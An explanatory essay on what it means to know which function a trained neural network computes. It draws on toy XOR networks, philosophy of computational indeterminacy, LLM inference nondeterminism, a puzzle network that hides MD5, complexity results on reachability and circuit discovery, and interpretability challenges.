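# What Counts as Knowing Which Function a Trained Neural Network Computes

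## What does it mean to say that a neural network computes a function?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by repeated multiplication and addition. The input numbers may stand for the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and the output numbers may stand for a diagnosis or guesses about the next word. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the multipliers. The people who build a network can therefore print out every step of its arithmetic and still say, as many do, that they do not know what it computes. Whether they are right depends on what counts as knowing. It might require a description of the network that is exact, that a person can use, that matches how the network gets its answers, or that rests on good reasons, perhaps on a proof. All these requirements assume that there is a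 definite function to describe, which is less simple than it seems.

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a fixed number (a weight), adds the products and another fixed number (a bias), and applies a simple rule to the total. The most common rule is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero (ReLU(z) = max(0, z)). The result is the unit's activation, which changes with the input, unlike the weights and bias.

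Training begins with random weights and biases, which together are the network's parameters. The procedure runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these steps, often millions of times. The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* describes the aim, for networks without feedback connections, as learning "deterministic mappings" from inputs to outputs.

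### One function, many procedures

A mapping of that kind is a function in the mathematical sense. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) take a function to be simply a set of ordered pairs, each pairing an input with an output. This definition leaves out how to get from the input to the output. A step-by-step procedure for doing that is an algorithm, and many algorithms can produce the same pairs.

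A very small network shows the difference. It takes two numbers, x and y, and has two hidden units, A = ReLU(x + y) and B = ReLU(x + y − 1). Its output is A − 2B, or written out:

f(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1)

Study notes on the same textbook chapter, *deep feedforward networks*, give these parameters as an exact solution for XOR ("exclusive or"), the logical function that returns 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The notes add that training would not necessarily produce such clean numbers. The solution is easy to check by hand. At (1, 0), A is 1 and B is 0, so the output is 1. At (1, 1), A is 2 and B is 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

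The table shows the network alongside two other recipes. One compares x with y and returns 1 if they differ. The other adds x and y and takes the remainder after dividing by 2, written "x + y mod 2".

| Input (x, y) | f(x, y) | 1 if x differs from y, otherwise 0 | x + y mod 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
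| (2, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The columns are identical on the four pairs of bits, so "x differs from y", "x + y mod 2" and "XOR" all name the same function there, even though comparing two numbers and finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 2 are different procedures. Below the fourth row, the columns differ. The sentence "this network computes XOR" is therefore true over the four pairs of bits. Over all pairs of real numbers it is neither true nor false, because XOR has no value at inputs such as (3, 0) unless someone extends its definition.

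The domain of a claim about a function is the set of inputs the claim covers. Over all pairs of real numbers x and y, the network computes a function with no everyday name. Its output depends only on the sum s = x + y. The output is 0 until s reaches 0, rises linearly to 1 at s = 1, and then falls at the same rate forever, passing through 0 at s = 2.

Other networks share the first four rows and differ elsewhere. ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x), which is the distance between x and y, also gives XOR on bits, but at (3, 0) it gives 3. Applying one more ReLU to the output of f changes the value at (3, 0) to 0 and leaves the values on bits unchanged. All three networks compute XOR over bits, but they compute three different functions over the real numbers, so it makes no sense to ask which is "really" the XOR network. The function a network computes is the pairing of inputs with outputs that it produces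 over a stated domain, whether or not its makers wanted that pairing.

### The reading of the numbers

So far 0 has meant "false" and 1 has meant "true". Nothing in the arithmetic requires this.

Fresco and colleagues describe the standard illustration, an electrical gate with two input wires and one output wire. Each wire carries either a low voltage, between 0.2 and 0.7 volts, or a high one, between 1.0 and 1.5 volts, and the output is high only when both inputs are high. The same hardware is an AND gate if an engineer takes high to mean "true" and an OR gate if the engineer takes low to mean "true", because the output is low whenever either input is low. Similarly, if we swap 0 and 1 everywhere in the first four rows of the table, the network no longer computes XOR and instead returns 1 when its two inputs are the same.

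Some functions stay the same under the swap. Negation, which turns true into false and false into true, is still negation. Fresco and colleagues point out that any circuit built entirely from such "self-dual" parts computes the same function on either reading. For AND, OR and XOR, they hold that the physics does not determine which function the device computes, and that there may be no fact of the matter. They do not think this indeterminacy needs fixing. Defining the function in terms of the voltages themselves would remove it, but they observe that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions, which defeats the purpose of talking about functions at all.

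The philosopher Oron Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, holds that what a system's states stand for determines which mathematical function the system computes. He would describe a device that links two sensors to a movable arm as an OR gate in one set-up, and the same device as an AND gate in another, where the arm moves only if both sensors are active. Frances Egan, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, replies that the causal organization is the same in both set-ups and that the difference lies in how the device responds to different input voltages. Whoever is right about brains, the dispute can be resolved in practice for an engineered system, because the engineers specify what the inputs and outputs stand for, and the claim about the function includes that specification.

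Before anyone assigns meanings to a device's physical states, someone has to decide which states count as the same. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, treat this as a separate source of ambiguity. They describe a gate with three voltage bands: low, middle and high. Grouping the middle band with the low one makes the output high when exactly one input is high, which is XOR. Grouping it with the high one gives OR. They also show that ambiguity of meaning extends well beyond logic. A device that adds will multiply if its user reads each number x as standing for 2 to the power x, so that 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 × 4 = 8. Slide rules work this way, since they add lengths and their printed scales let the user read the sum as a product.

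Wolpert and Korbel (2025) give the general form of the idea in *What does it mean for a system to compute?* An encoding assigns to each abstract state a set of physical states, with no overlap between the sets, and a decoding maps physical states back to abstract ones. A physical system emulates an abstract computation if, from any physical state in the set for an input, it always reaches a state in the set for the right output. By this definition, the little network does not compute XOR if we read every number below 0.5 as the bit 0 and every other number as the bit 1, because at (0.4, 0.4) both inputs read as 0 and the output, 0.8, reads as 1. It does compute XOR if we admit only inputs within 0.1 of 0 or 1, because every output then lies within 0.2 of the correct bit.

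Wolpert and Korbel also prove that many physical systems perform infinitely many different computations, depending on the decoding. Claims about what a system computes can still be meaningful if no real computation is allowed in the encoding or decoding, a constraint that they say people often impose without stating it. Without this constraint, a pair of wires that merely carries x and y from one end to the other would count as computing XOR, because the person at the far end could apply XOR while reading them. They propose requiring that the encoding and decoding maps be computable in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This rules out decoders that do very hard computations, but XOR is easy to compute, so the wires would still count as computing it. Small functions need a stricter rule, such as fixing the decoding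 before looking at the system.

Engineers decide in advance what a network's inputs and outputs represent, but nobody assigns meanings to the activations in between, so researchers who want to understand them have to propose an interpretation. A feature is a property of the input that researchers take a neuron, or a direction among the activations (a weighted combination of several neurons), to represent. A circuit is a part of the network that they think performs a particular computation. They often test these proposals by ablation, which means removing an internal value, or replacing it with another, and seeing how the output changes.

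All three terms apply to the XOR network. Over the bits, unit B is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three pairs, so one may say that it represents the feature "both inputs are 1", and that B and the weights leading into it form a small AND circuit. Ablating B by setting it to zero changes the four outputs to 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the network now counts ones. Replacing B with its average over the four pairs, 0.25, gives −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 instead, so the effect of an ablation depends on the replacement value. The label "both inputs are 1" also holds only on a limited domain, since at (3, 0) neither input is 1 but B is 2.

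### What a language model's output is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network produces a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the text is "So long and thanks for" and the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The program that runs the model then picks a token, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding, while drawing a token at random according to the probabilities is called sampling.

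"The function that the model computes" could therefore pair a text with a list of scores, a list of probabilities, or a single top token. These are three different functions, and the second and third each discard information that the previous one keeps. Adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lowering the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.40 and spreading the difference over rare words leaves "all" as the top token. Two models can thus give the same top token for every text even if all their scores differ.

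A sampled token is not a function of the text, because the same text can lead to different tokens. One can get a function by counting the random draw as part of the input, or by taking the whole distribution as the output. Users sometimes interpret the output more coarsely. For example, Jurafsky and Martin describe classifying the sentiment of a sentence by prompting the model for it and comparing the probabilities of two next tokens, "positive" and "negative". This is a decoding in Wolpert and Korbel's sense, and it yields a function with two possible outputs, although the vocabulary has many thousands of tokens.

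### Rounding and batching

Greedy decoding often produces different text for the same prompt, even though in principle it should produce the same text every time. The reasons for this affect which function we can say a running model computes.

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, and round after each operation. The order in which numbers are added can therefore change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He at the AI company Thinking Machines, gives two examples. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. He also took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

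Horace He attributes the varying outputs of language models to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the graphics processor (GPU) splits up its sums. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server returns exactly the same outputs, but a user controls only one of those requests and so may see the output change for no visible reason. A common explanation is that the GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, which makes the order of the additions unpredictable. He shows that this is not what happens when a language model runs. The same multiplication of two large matrices, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gave results identical to the last bit.

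The effect is large. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with greedy decoding, and got 80 different texts. The texts were all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". After Thinking Machines replaced the relevant low-level routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 55, or 42 with an improved routine.

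Fixing the order of addition on one machine does not guarantee the same results on another. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists GPU models, driver versions and library updates among the causes of different low-level results, and gives an example in which a different execution changes the top token from "eggs" to "butter". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that the outputs varied. Using 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones nearly eliminated the variation in the top token's probability. Models that write out long chains of reasoning are affected most, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the output.

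The function a deployed language model computes could mean at least three things. The first is the model's formula evaluated with exact arithmetic, which no machine does. The second is what the same weights compute on a particular machine, with particular software and a fixed order of addition. This function is exact to the last bit but of little interest to anyone with a different machine. The third is what a busy server computes, taking all the requests it is processing together as its input. For most purposes, it is sensible to make claims about the ideal formula and state how far real machines may deviate from it. This works well for scores, where small rounding errors usually stay small, but less well for top tokens, because a tiny error can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied.

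Rounding does not affect the XOR network when its inputs are bits, because its sums then involve only small whole numbers, which computers add exactly. With other inputs, rounding can change the output. At (0.1, 0.2), the formula gives 0.3, but a computer using ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers gives 0.30000000000000004.

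## If every weight is known, what is left to know?

In one sense, nothing about a network's function is unknown once every weight is known. The weights and biases, together with a rule for rounding, specify the function completely, and anyone who has them can calculate the output for any single input. The training code, the training data, the random seed (the number from which the computer generates its "random" choices) and a machine that always adds in the same order together also specify the function completely, because rerunning the training gives the same weights to the last bit. Fewer than 100 lines of code are enough to define a network that learns to recognize objects, although the trained network has millions of weights.

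Knowing every weight leaves most questions about a network as open as before. Nobody can tell by reading the weights, let alone the training code, whether an object recognizer will ever mistake a cloud for a ship. The usual way to find out is to run it on pictures of clouds. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) points out that researchers know all of an artificial network's connections, the behavior of every neuron, the learning rule and the whole training history. It uses a guideline from the physicist Richard Feynman to raise the question of whether anyone can say something about such a network's behavior without simulating it in detail.

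Part of the difficulty is size. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, calls a network "inference-opaque" if experts cannot tell by inspecting it why, in general, it gives the outputs it does. To find the source of this opacity, he starts with models that people read easily, such as small decision trees, and adds one suspected property at a time. A decision tree is a nest of if-else rules such as "if the object is red, then if it is a cylinder, return 1". A tree with a million nested rules is opaque, even though each rule is plain. Nonlinearity does not explain the opacity, because small decision trees are already nonlinear. Of the five properties he considers, he finds that only size is enough to produce this kind of opacity.

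Even so, shrinking a large network does not always make it readable.

### A puzzle with every weight on view

Jane Street, a trading firm, published a neural network as a puzzle and released all its weights. Such puzzles usually let solvers see only inputs and outputs, but the designers wanted solvers to have to examine the network's internals to work out what it did. The instructions gave one example, the input "vegetable dog" with the output 0, and suggested starting with the last two layers. The network returned 0 for almost every input, and the designers had made sure that solvers couldn't simply use training methods to work backward from a nonzero output.

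The firm's account follows a university student named Alex. He saw at once that nobody had trained this network, because all its weights were whole numbers. It had about 2,500 linear layers, the ones that compute weighted sums, and these were about half of the total. The end of the network was easy to read. The second-to-last layer received three copies of a 16-byte number v (a byte is a whole number from 0 to 255), and its biases encoded a fixed 16-byte number x. For each byte, the last two layers computed

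ReLU(v − x + 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x − 1)

which is 1 if v equals x and 0 for any other whole number. This is the formula of the XOR network, with s = v − x + 1, plus a third term that stops the output from falling below 0. The last layer added the sixteen results and subtracted 15, so the total was positive only if all sixteen bytes matched.

That left the question of how the other layers turned the input into v. Alex spent hours looking for readable sub-networks, then tried to make a computer find the input for him. ReLU is not linear, but linear conditions can describe each ReLU unit if a whole-number variable is added to indicate whether the unit's total is negative. The network then becomes an integer program, a list of linear conditions on whole numbers. Alex ran a standard solver for such programs, but it never finished.

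So he made the problem smaller. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the units just passed a value along, and he merged these with their neighbors. Where all the weights into a unit were positive, its total could never be negative, so he dropped the ReLU. He also merged units that had identical inputs. These steps cut the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 without changing its function, but the solver still did not finish. Next he worked out, layer by layer, the largest value each node could take, and found that many nodes could only be 0 or 1. That let him switch to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The reduced problem had 200,000 variables, which the solver cut to 20,000 in a day before it stopped making progress.

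Alex then thought about the designers. They had presumably made a puzzle that someone could solve, yet search had failed on its core, so he thought it might contain a function designed to be hard to reverse, such as a hash function. A hash function quickly turns a text into a fixed-length string of bits, but finding a text that gives a chosen string is very hard. The layer widths followed a pattern of length 48 that repeated 32 times. Alex asked ChatGPT which common hash functions work in 32 blocks, and learned that nearly all of them do. To choose among them, he typed strings into the network, computed several hashes of the same strings with ordinary programs, and compared the results with the values near the end of the network. Only MD5, which has a 16-byte output, matched.

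Alex had no proof that the network always computed MD5, and it gave the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters. He spent two days on this flaw, hoping it would let him run the function backward. He had the AI model Gemini write an ordinary MD5 program, recorded the values of each variable in it, and searched the network's 32 blocks for neurons that held the same values. He could then follow a long input through the network until the values stopped matching the program's. The cause was in the first seven layers, which compute the length of the input in bits and should store it in four bytes, lowest byte first. A length of 384 should become 128, 1, 0, 0, because 384 is 128 + 1 × 256. The network stored 384, 0, 0, 0 and passed the oversized number on. Inputs could have only 55 different lengths, so Alex checked how the network handled each one and learned enough to write a modified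 MD5 with the same mistake.

This did not help him reverse the hash. When he reported the flaw to Jane Street, he learned that it was unintentional, and the firm encouraged him to try again. The answer was two lower-case English words separated by a space, which the designers had meant solvers to find by trial and error. Alex had already tried pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words, and he found the answer when he used a longer list.

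What people knew about the function changed several times, although the weights stayed the same. On the first evening, Alex could compute any output but had no idea what the outputs depended on. He then read two layers and learned something exact and certain about a small part of the network. The MD5 guess gave him much more, since he could now predict v with an ordinary program and understood why his solvers had failed. But he had checked the guess on only some strings, and it was wrong for long inputs. The designers had far better grounds for the same belief, because they had chosen the algorithm and set every weight themselves, but the flaw still surprised them.

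The designers also knew an input that gives a nonzero output from the start, whereas Alex learned one last. Someone can know that the network compares the MD5 hash of its input with x without knowing any input that matches. Other texts besides the known pair of words almost certainly match x too, because there are vastly more texts of up to 55 characters than the 2¹²⁸ possible hashes. Neither Alex's description nor the designers' identifies any of these other texts.

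### Hard questions about simple networks

The designers chose a function that is hard to reverse, but computer scientists have also asked how hard such questions are for ReLU networks in general. The basic question, called reachability, is whether any input in a given set makes a given network produce an output in another given set. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Computer scientists widely believe that no such method exists.

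Very simple networks are enough to make the problem hard. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved that it remains NP-complete for networks with a single layer of ReLU units. Their expanded article, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), gives a construction that one can follow by hand. It starts from a logical formula, for example

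(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d)

and asks whether some choice of true and false for a, b, c and d makes all three brackets true. This is an instance of 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The matching network takes four numbers between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and returns

|a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| + |d − ½| − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a − b + c − 1) − ReLU(b − c − d)

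Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), so the network has eleven hidden units. The four absolute values add up to at most 2, and they reach 2 only if every input is 0 or 1. Each of the last three terms is a penalty for one bracket, and when the inputs are 0s and 1s it subtracts 1 if the bracket is false and nothing if it is true. The output can therefore reach 2 if and only if some choice of 0s and 1s makes the whole formula true. Here, setting a = c = 0 and b = d = 1 makes it true. With all four inputs at 0, the first bracket is false and the output is 1.

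With four variables there are only 16 choices to check, but with 300 there are 2³⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The larger network would be just as easy to read, with a clear role for every hidden unit, but for some formulas nobody would have a practical way to tell whether its output ever reaches the maximum.

The problem is hard because each ReLU unit has two possible states. It is active if its total is positive, and otherwise it outputs zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, and fast methods can settle the question. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns of states. Sälzer and Lange show that reachability takes only polynomial time if there is a fixed limit on the number of ReLU units.

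They also found a mistake in the original proof that bears directly on what it takes to know a function. Katz and colleagues needed a way to force inputs to be close to 0 or 1. They used a tiny network with two ReLU units,

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1)

where ε is a small number. They claimed that, for x between 0 and 1, the output lies between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or of 1. But if ε is 0.1 and x is 0.5, both units give 0, so the output lies in the required range although x is right in the middle. The condition excludes nothing. Sälzer and Lange replaced the tiny network with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and at no other point, and the theorem survived. Specialists in proving things about networks had wrongly described a network of two hidden units that they had designed themselves.

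### Searching for circuits

Reachability concerns only inputs and outputs. Researchers who look for circuits want to know which parts of a network produce its outputs, and finding those parts can be even harder in the worst case. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied many versions of this search in multi-layer perceptrons, plain layered networks like the ones above. In one version, the goal is to find a sufficient circuit, a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are removed.

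The answer depends heavily on the inputs it has to cover. In the XOR network, ablating unit B changes the output only at (1, 1). So unit A alone is a sufficient circuit for the other three pairs of bits, but only the whole network is sufficient for all four.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size for a single input is NP-complete. Requiring the circuit to match the network on every input moves the problem into a class that computer scientists believe is harder, partly because checking a proposed circuit then means ruling out a mismatch on any input. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow or a circuit close to the smallest is acceptable.

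Quasi-minimal circuits, unlike minimal ones, are easy to find. A quasi-minimal circuit reproduces the output for a given input and includes at least one neuron whose removal would change that output, though it may also include unnecessary neurons. One can find such a circuit by deleting neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. In the XOR network at (1, 0), deleting B changes nothing and then deleting A changes the output to 0, so A is the circuit. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty explains the mixed record of automated circuit-finding. A well-known method deletes components one by one if the effect on the output is small. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. The circuits it returns can look right on the test inputs, contain unnecessary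 parts, and fail on other inputs.

All these theorems are about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no single method answers the question quickly for every network, but a particular trained network may still be easy. Katz and colleagues examined 45 networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU units and so, in principle, up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns to consider. Their program still proved several properties, for example that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Many of the ReLU units turned out not to matter to the search.

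It is also unclear how closely trained networks resemble the ones in the proofs, which encode logic problems. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have internal structure that makes circuits easier to find. They think the evidence so far points the other way, because existing methods often disagree or find circuits that do not behave like the full network. That evidence is suggestive, but the methods may be failing because they are poor, not because the problem is hard. The MD5 network shows that standard solvers can fail on a specific network, although its designers built it around a function known for being hard to reverse.

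### A computable function that nobody can pick out

In the examples so far, someone had a program for the function and could not answer questions about it. The logician Hartley Rogers gave an example in which the program itself is missing. Let g(n) be 1 if the decimals of π contain a run of n fives, and 0 otherwise. The obvious way to compute g(n) is to search through the decimals of π. The search will find the run if it exists, but otherwise it will go on forever and never return 0.

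The function is still computable. A function is computable if some program gives the right value for every input, whether or not anyone can identify the program. If π contains runs of fives of every length, "always return 1" computes g. Otherwise there is a longest run, of some length k, and "return 1 if n is at most k, otherwise return 0" computes g. One of these one-line programs must be correct, but nobody knows which.

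Once g drops to 0, it can never return to 1, because a long run of fives contains all the shorter ones. Many mathematicians also suspect that the decimals of π behave like random digits, which would mean g is always 1, but nobody has proved this. Logicians have since replaced π with a number constructed so that some program is still certain to be right, but nobody can prove that any particular program is the right one.

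Someone who has all of a network's weights, by contrast, knows exactly which program computes the function, because the network is that program, but still has to work out what the program does overall.

### Names that end the question

The same thing happens with numbers, where it is easier to see what an answer looks like. "The product of 17 and 23" picks out exactly one number, but it still makes sense to ask which number that is. The answer "391" settles that question. The philosopher Saul Kripke called notations that settle it "buck-stoppers", and held in *Wittgenstein, Russell, and Our Concept of the Natural Numbers* that ours are decimal numerals and the corresponding number words.

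His explanation was that a proper notation reveals structure. The numeral 391 shows a number made of three hundreds, nine tens and a one. In *On the Buck-Stopping Identification of Numbers*, Kim (2021) argues that this account has some counterintuitive consequences and looks for an alternative in the way people specify numbers. Familiarity must play some part, because the binary numeral 110000111 has the same kind of structure as 391 and names the same number, but most people who read it would still want to know which number it is.

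*Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers* (Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels, 2022) takes up Kripke's further point that computing something is closely tied to knowing which thing it is. Its example is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 391 and 299, the algorithm divides 391 by 299, which leaves a remainder of 92, and then divides 299 by 92, which leaves 23. Since 23 divides 92 exactly, the answer is 23, and someone who has followed the steps knows which number the greatest common divisor is. An algorithm that returned the phrase "the greatest common divisor of 391 and 299" would always be correct, but nobody would learn anything from it.

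On a very small domain, a table of values shows which function we have, much as a decimal numeral shows which number we have. There are only 16 functions from two bits to one bit, and the output column 0, 1, 1, 0 identifies XOR. But for 20 bits, the table has more than a million rows, and someone who had read them all might well still ask what the function was.

Weights lack two advantages of decimal numerals. Two numerals name the same number only if their digits are the same (ignoring zeros at the front), and it is easy to see from them which of two numbers is larger, or whether a number is even. Katz and colleagues use as their running example a small network whose output always equals its input. One can write such a network as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and infinitely many other networks compute the same function. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, changes the list of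 weights but not the function. Søgaard points out that ten items can already be ordered in more than 3.5 million ways.

Checking whether two networks ever differ by at least a given amount is another case of the reachability problem. One can join them into a single network that subtracts one output from the other, then check whether the result ever reaches that amount.

A better notation could help only so much. If a computer could quickly translate any ReLU network into some notation, and then quickly answer any reachability question from it, the two steps together would be a fast method for an NP-complete problem. If no such method exists, then for any notation, either the translation is slow for some networks or some questions remain hard after it.

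The name of a function can still be very helpful. Alex learned a great deal from the name "MD5" because the function already had a published algorithm, ready-made programs and a reputation for being hard to reverse. Someone who had never heard of hash functions would have learned almost nothing from it. A trained network may compute a function that has no such name because nobody has encountered it before.

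### Four conditions

People who say that nobody knows what a network computes may have different complaints. One can sort what they want into four conditions on a description of the function over a stated domain, though this division is not standard. For each condition, the table gives a description that meets it but fails another.

| Condition | What it requires | A description that meets it | A condition that the same description fails |
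|---|---|---|---|
| Exactness | The description agrees with the network on the whole domain, or within a stated error | The full list of weights of the MD5 network | Usability: Alex could do little with it except run the network |
| Usability | The description lets its holder answer questions about the function without simply running the network | "The network compares the MD5 hash of its input with x", for inputs of up to 55 characters | Exactness: the hash is wrong for long inputs |
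| Mechanism | The description matches how the network gets its outputs, as well as what they are | The formula for a 3SAT network with 300 variables, with a penalty term for each bracket | Usability: it may give no practical way to tell whether the output ever reaches the maximum |
| Warrant | There is good reason, up to proof, to believe that the description is right | "The output is 1 if x differs from y, otherwise 0", for the XOR network, after a check of all four pairs of bits | Mechanism: the network adds its inputs and never compares them |

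Exactness depends only on the description and the network, while warrant depends on someone's reasons for believing the description. The description "g always returns 1" may be exact, and anyone can use it, but nobody has proved it. The designers of the MD5 network had good reason to believe their description, but it was wrong for long inputs. Warrant can range from a few matching outputs to a proof that covers every input. Researchers have such proofs for some properties of some trained networks.

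How usable a formula is depends on the question. The formula for the 3SAT network makes it easy to tell what happens if someone removes a bracket from the logical formula, but hard to tell whether the output can reach its maximum. Which questions matter depends on what the knowledge is for.

What counts as the mechanism depends on how much detail one wants. Alex matched the variables of an MD5 program to groups of neurons, which was detailed enough to locate the flaw. MD5 also adds numbers and discards any overflow, and the designers needed about 20 layers to build an adder that does this. Describing these layers only as adding two values matches the network at the level of variables but leaves out how the layers carry digits from one column to the next.

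## Is the function a network was trained to compute the one it does compute?

People usually describe a trained network by naming its task. A developer who trains a network on photographs labeled "cat" or "dog" will say that it tells cats from dogs. That description may refer to any of three different functions: the one the developer had in mind, the one that produced the labels, and the one the network computes.

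The training target is the function that produced the labels. If a worker labels a photograph of a cat "dog", the target gives "dog" for that photograph, although the developer wanted "cat". The trained network may output either. The developer's wishes affect training only through the labels and a few other choices, such as the network's size, so nothing in the training marks this label as a mistake. The MD5 network had no training target, because its designers set every weight themselves, but the function it computed still differed from the one they wanted for long inputs.

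### Two secret labeling programs

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, posted two challenges to test whether anyone could study a network and work out the function it was trained to compute. He wrote two labeling programs, trained a small network on the labels from each, and published the networks but kept the programs secret. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper explains that he wanted a problem the solvers had not picked. He thought that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the procedures inside networks, had too often chosen networks and tasks that suited their methods. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn took on both challenges at a hackathon and needed about 24 working hours for each.

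The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. The secret program compared each image with one fixed picture of the digit 1, added up the pixel-by-pixel differences in brightness, and gave the label 1 if the total was small or large and 0 if it was in between. In a layer of 200 neurons, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found 48 that responded to images resembling the picture and 31 that responded to images resembling its negative. The other 121 did nothing useful. The network output 1 if either group was active enough.

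They wrote the rule differently from Casper. They multiplied each pixel q of the image by p − ½, where p is the matching pixel of the picture, added up the products, and gave the label 0 if the sum fell in a middle range. This rule is almost the same as Casper's. If p is exactly 0 or 1, then |q − p| = p − 2q(p − ½), so Casper's total is a constant minus twice their sum, and a middle range of one corresponds to a middle range of the other.

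Casper confirmed that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had found the target function. Another person had already found it just by trying inputs, helped by a hint that showed the picture. But Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's rule matched the network's output on only 96.2% of images, and the network's accuracy on test images was 95.6%. They thought the network's errors plausibly explained the mismatch. That is reasonable if the target is the standard, but as a description of the network, the rule is wrong on the other 3.8% of images.

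### A target that the network did not learn

The second network takes two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, which makes 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. It is a small transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. The secret program kept a running total, z:

1. Start with z = 0. Add 3 if x² < 200√y, and subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
2. Round x^1.5 down to a whole number, divide it by 8 and take the remainder. Add the remainder minus 5 to z.
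3. If y < 133 − x and z < −3, add 5.5 to z.
4. The label is 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise.

For x = 40, x^1.5 is about 252.98, and 252 leaves a remainder of 4, so step 2 adds −1. Step 3 does not apply to any input in this table.

| Input (x, y) | Is x² < 200√y? | Is y² < 600√x? | z | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 61) | 1600 < 1562: no | 3721 < 3795: yes | −2 − 1 = −3 | 0 |
| (40, 64) | 1600 < 1600: no | 4096 < 3795: no | −1 | 0 |
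| (40, 65) | 1600 < 1612: yes | 4225 < 3795: no | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 |

At (40, 64) the two sides of the first comparison are equal. If Casper had meant "at most" but typed "less than", the label there would follow what he typed rather than what he meant.

He trained the network on about half of the 12,769 pairs. It agreed with the target on 98.6% of all the pairs and disagreed on about 180, most of which he had held back from training.

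Heimersheim and Hobbhahn began with attention, the step in which a transformer copies information from one position in its input to another, in proportions that depend on the input. They froze these proportions at their averages, and the network still gave its usual answer for 92.9% of the pairs. With attention frozen, the network's internal state after this step is a list of 128 numbers, the sum of a list that depends only on x, a list that depends only on y, and a constant. They found that only two directions in this state mattered much, and they called these directions filters. Along each one, the network in effect looks up one number for x and another for y and adds them. An input passes a filter if its sum is on the right side of a threshold. The later layers do little more than check whether the input passes both filters, and the network outputs 1 if it does.

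They tested the explanation by causal scrubbing, which replaces internal values with values from other inputs wherever the explanation implies this should not matter. They replaced the other 126 directions at random and swapped each filter's value for another on the same side of its threshold. When an input failed one filter, they also replaced the other filter's value freely, since an AND is false if either part is false. With all these replacements made at once, the network kept about 94% of its performance.

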